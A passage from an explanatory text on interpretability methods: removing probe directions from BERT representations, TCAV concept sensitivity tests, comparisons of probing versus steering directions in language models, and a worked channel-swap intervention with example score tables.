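Once the researchers delete the probe's direction $w$, every representation has the same value along it, so that probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they train one, delete its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. Then they pass the altered representation to the rest of the network and measure how its behaviour changes.

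They applied this to BERT's last layer, which has 768 numbers per word, and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. Without any removal, it was right 94% of the time, which is high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
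|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

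A probe could detect phrase boundaries about 25 points better than the base rate, yet removing information about them did not harm the network's performance. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it a great deal. Across the six properties tested, there was no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, though six are too few to rule one out.

The result for phrases depends on the task. When BERT predicted words hidden from it, as it did in training, it was right 57.7% of the time. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it guesses a word from its context. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may also have used them in earlier layers, which would explain the missing effect.

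The main objection to the method is that removing one property can damage others. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves little information of any kind, and random deletion did almost as much harm. To test this, the researchers gave the network the correct label for the removed property as extra input and retrained its final stage. If the removal had taken out only that property, performance should recover. It reached 93–97% for the other properties but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had also destroyed something else. Adding labels and retraining improved even the intact network by three to four points, so the fair comparison is somewhat higher than the original 94%. By that standard, the recovery for the 45 tags was also incomplete.

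A small effect is also ambiguous, because the method removes only the information a linear probe can detect, and a later layer could still use the rest.

### Moving a representation towards a concept

A researcher can also ask what would happen if there were slightly more of a property, instead of removing it. TCAV, the concept test described earlier as a way to find planted faults, is based on this idea. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

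To test whether fur matters for "dog", a researcher collects photographs of fur and a set of random photographs, runs the network on both, and trains a linear classifier to separate their representations in one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards fur. For each photograph $x$, TCAV computes the sensitivity that TextCAVs later borrowed, $S_k(x)=\nabla_h s_k(h(x))\cdot v$, which is how fast the score for class $k$ rises as the representation starts to move towards fur. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs $X_k$ of that class for which it rises at all:

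$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A TCAV score near 1 means that fur nearly always raises the "dog" score, and a TCAV score near 0 means that fur nearly always lowers it. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the small network, the "dog" score is a weighted sum of the 64 channel averages, so at that layer the sensitivity is the same for every photograph, and the TCAV score would be 1 even if fur raised the "dog" score by a tiny amount. The test is more informative in an earlier layer, where the sensitivity can vary between photographs.

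Any two sets of photographs give some vector, even if the photographs have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple hypotheses, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras in one layer where a single run had given a high score.

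A concept can pass the test without being important. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of only 0.52 is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and would easily pass. The runs all use the same photographs of the concept, so repeating them doesn't show whether those photographs were badly chosen. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a concept's vector can be entangled with other concepts. For example, if all the fur photographs show animals, the fur vector may point towards animals.

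To check TCAV against an approximately known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with captions written on them, some of which were wrong. A network that relied on the caption should do badly on photographs without one. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they differed in how much they used the picture to recognise cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

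### Do directions that detect a property also change behaviour?

The direction that best detects fur can differ from the direction in which adding fur changes the activations. Suppose channel 12's activation is the amount of fur plus the brightness of the photograph, and channel 40's activation is the brightness alone. The best probe for fur subtracts channel 40 from channel 12, which cancels the brightness. But adding fur to a photograph raises only channel 12. If the "dog" score is channel 12 plus twice channel 40, one more unit of fur raises the score by 1. A step along the probe's direction raises channel 12 by 1 and lowers channel 40 by 1, which changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1. TCAV with this vector would wrongly indicate that fur lowers the "dog" score.

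*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that in trained networks too, vectors from the usual classifier can give arbitrary TCAV scores. In a controlled test on pictures of birds, such a vector wrongly indicated that wings lowered a class score. Vectors based on how activations change with the concept gave the correct sign.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in three language models of 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared a range of directions

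$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average representations of texts with and without the property, and $\Sigma$ describes how representations vary within each group. With a large $\lambda$, the direction is simply the difference between the averages. With a small $\lambda$, it also cancels irrelevant variation, as subtracting channel 40 did. They used each direction both to detect a property and to steer the model, which means adding the direction to the representation and measuring the change in behaviour.

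Stronger pushes change more of the model's behavior, so the researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering in any of the three models. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and layer. The exact direction that worked best for steering varied with the layer and the texts. The researchers calculated the directions from a formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way. They also cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues in which a trained probe and the plain difference could detect a concept equally well but had different effects on the model.

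Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why directions differ in their effects. They tested 50 concepts in four language models and measured how much a small push $v$ raises the probability of words that express the concept. This change is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the change in the model's score for each word, and $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for others. Each word counts towards the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation in proportion to its current probability. The first factor is large if the later layers respond to the push, the second if the concept's words are plausible at this point in the text, and the third if the push favours those words over others. If the correlation is negative, pushing towards the concept makes its words less likely.

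For the first factor, probe directions scored 38% higher than random ones, but the difference between averages scored 26% higher than the probe directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted the training of probes to directions that the later layers respond to, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection became only 3% less accurate. Many directions can therefore detect a concept about equally well, and ordinary training does not favor those that affect the output.

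These experiments also show that a dramatic change after a strong push may mean that the representation has left its normal range. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already among the most likely 2.5%. In two of the models, large amounts of probability moved to other words only once the text had started to break down.

Changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction shows only that the direction can affect behaviour. Without the push, the activations might hardly ever vary along it. Removing the direction, or replacing the value along it with a normal one, better tests whether the model ordinarily depends on it.

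### Testing channel 12

For channel 12, a suitable intervention is to replace its activation with the value it would have if the dog had no fur. The researcher can use an image-editing model to copy a photograph of a dog on a lawn, making the fur smooth but leaving the dog's shape, its colour and the lawn unchanged. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use such a model to remove concepts from photographs, such as the grass around a golf ball, and measure how far the class probability falls.

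Suppose channel 12's average activation is 1.8 for the original and 0.6 for the copy. The researcher reruns the network on the original, but sets channel 12's average to 0.6 and leaves the other 63 as they were. A similar photograph produced the 0.6, so it is within the channel's normal range. The class scores are weighted sums of the averages, so no other channel can make up for the change and hide its effect.

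| Class | Weight from channel 12 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | −1.08 |
| Cat | 0.7 | −0.84 |
| Aeroplane | −0.2 | +0.24 |

The network uses channel 12, but mostly to tell dogs from aeroplanes. The lead of "dog" over "aeroplane" fell by 1.32, while its lead over "cat" fell by only 0.24. The 1.08 drop in the "dog" score alone doesn't show this difference.

The fully edited copy shows how much of the effect of fur passes through this channel. If "dog" loses 3.3 points of its lead over "aeroplane" in that copy, channel 12 accounts for 1.32 of them, or 40%, and other channels for the rest. The researcher would repeat the swap on a few hundred photographs, and then again with copies that replace the lawn with carpet and leave the fur unchanged. If channel 12's activation barely changes in those copies, its contribution to the "dog" score doesn't come from the grass.
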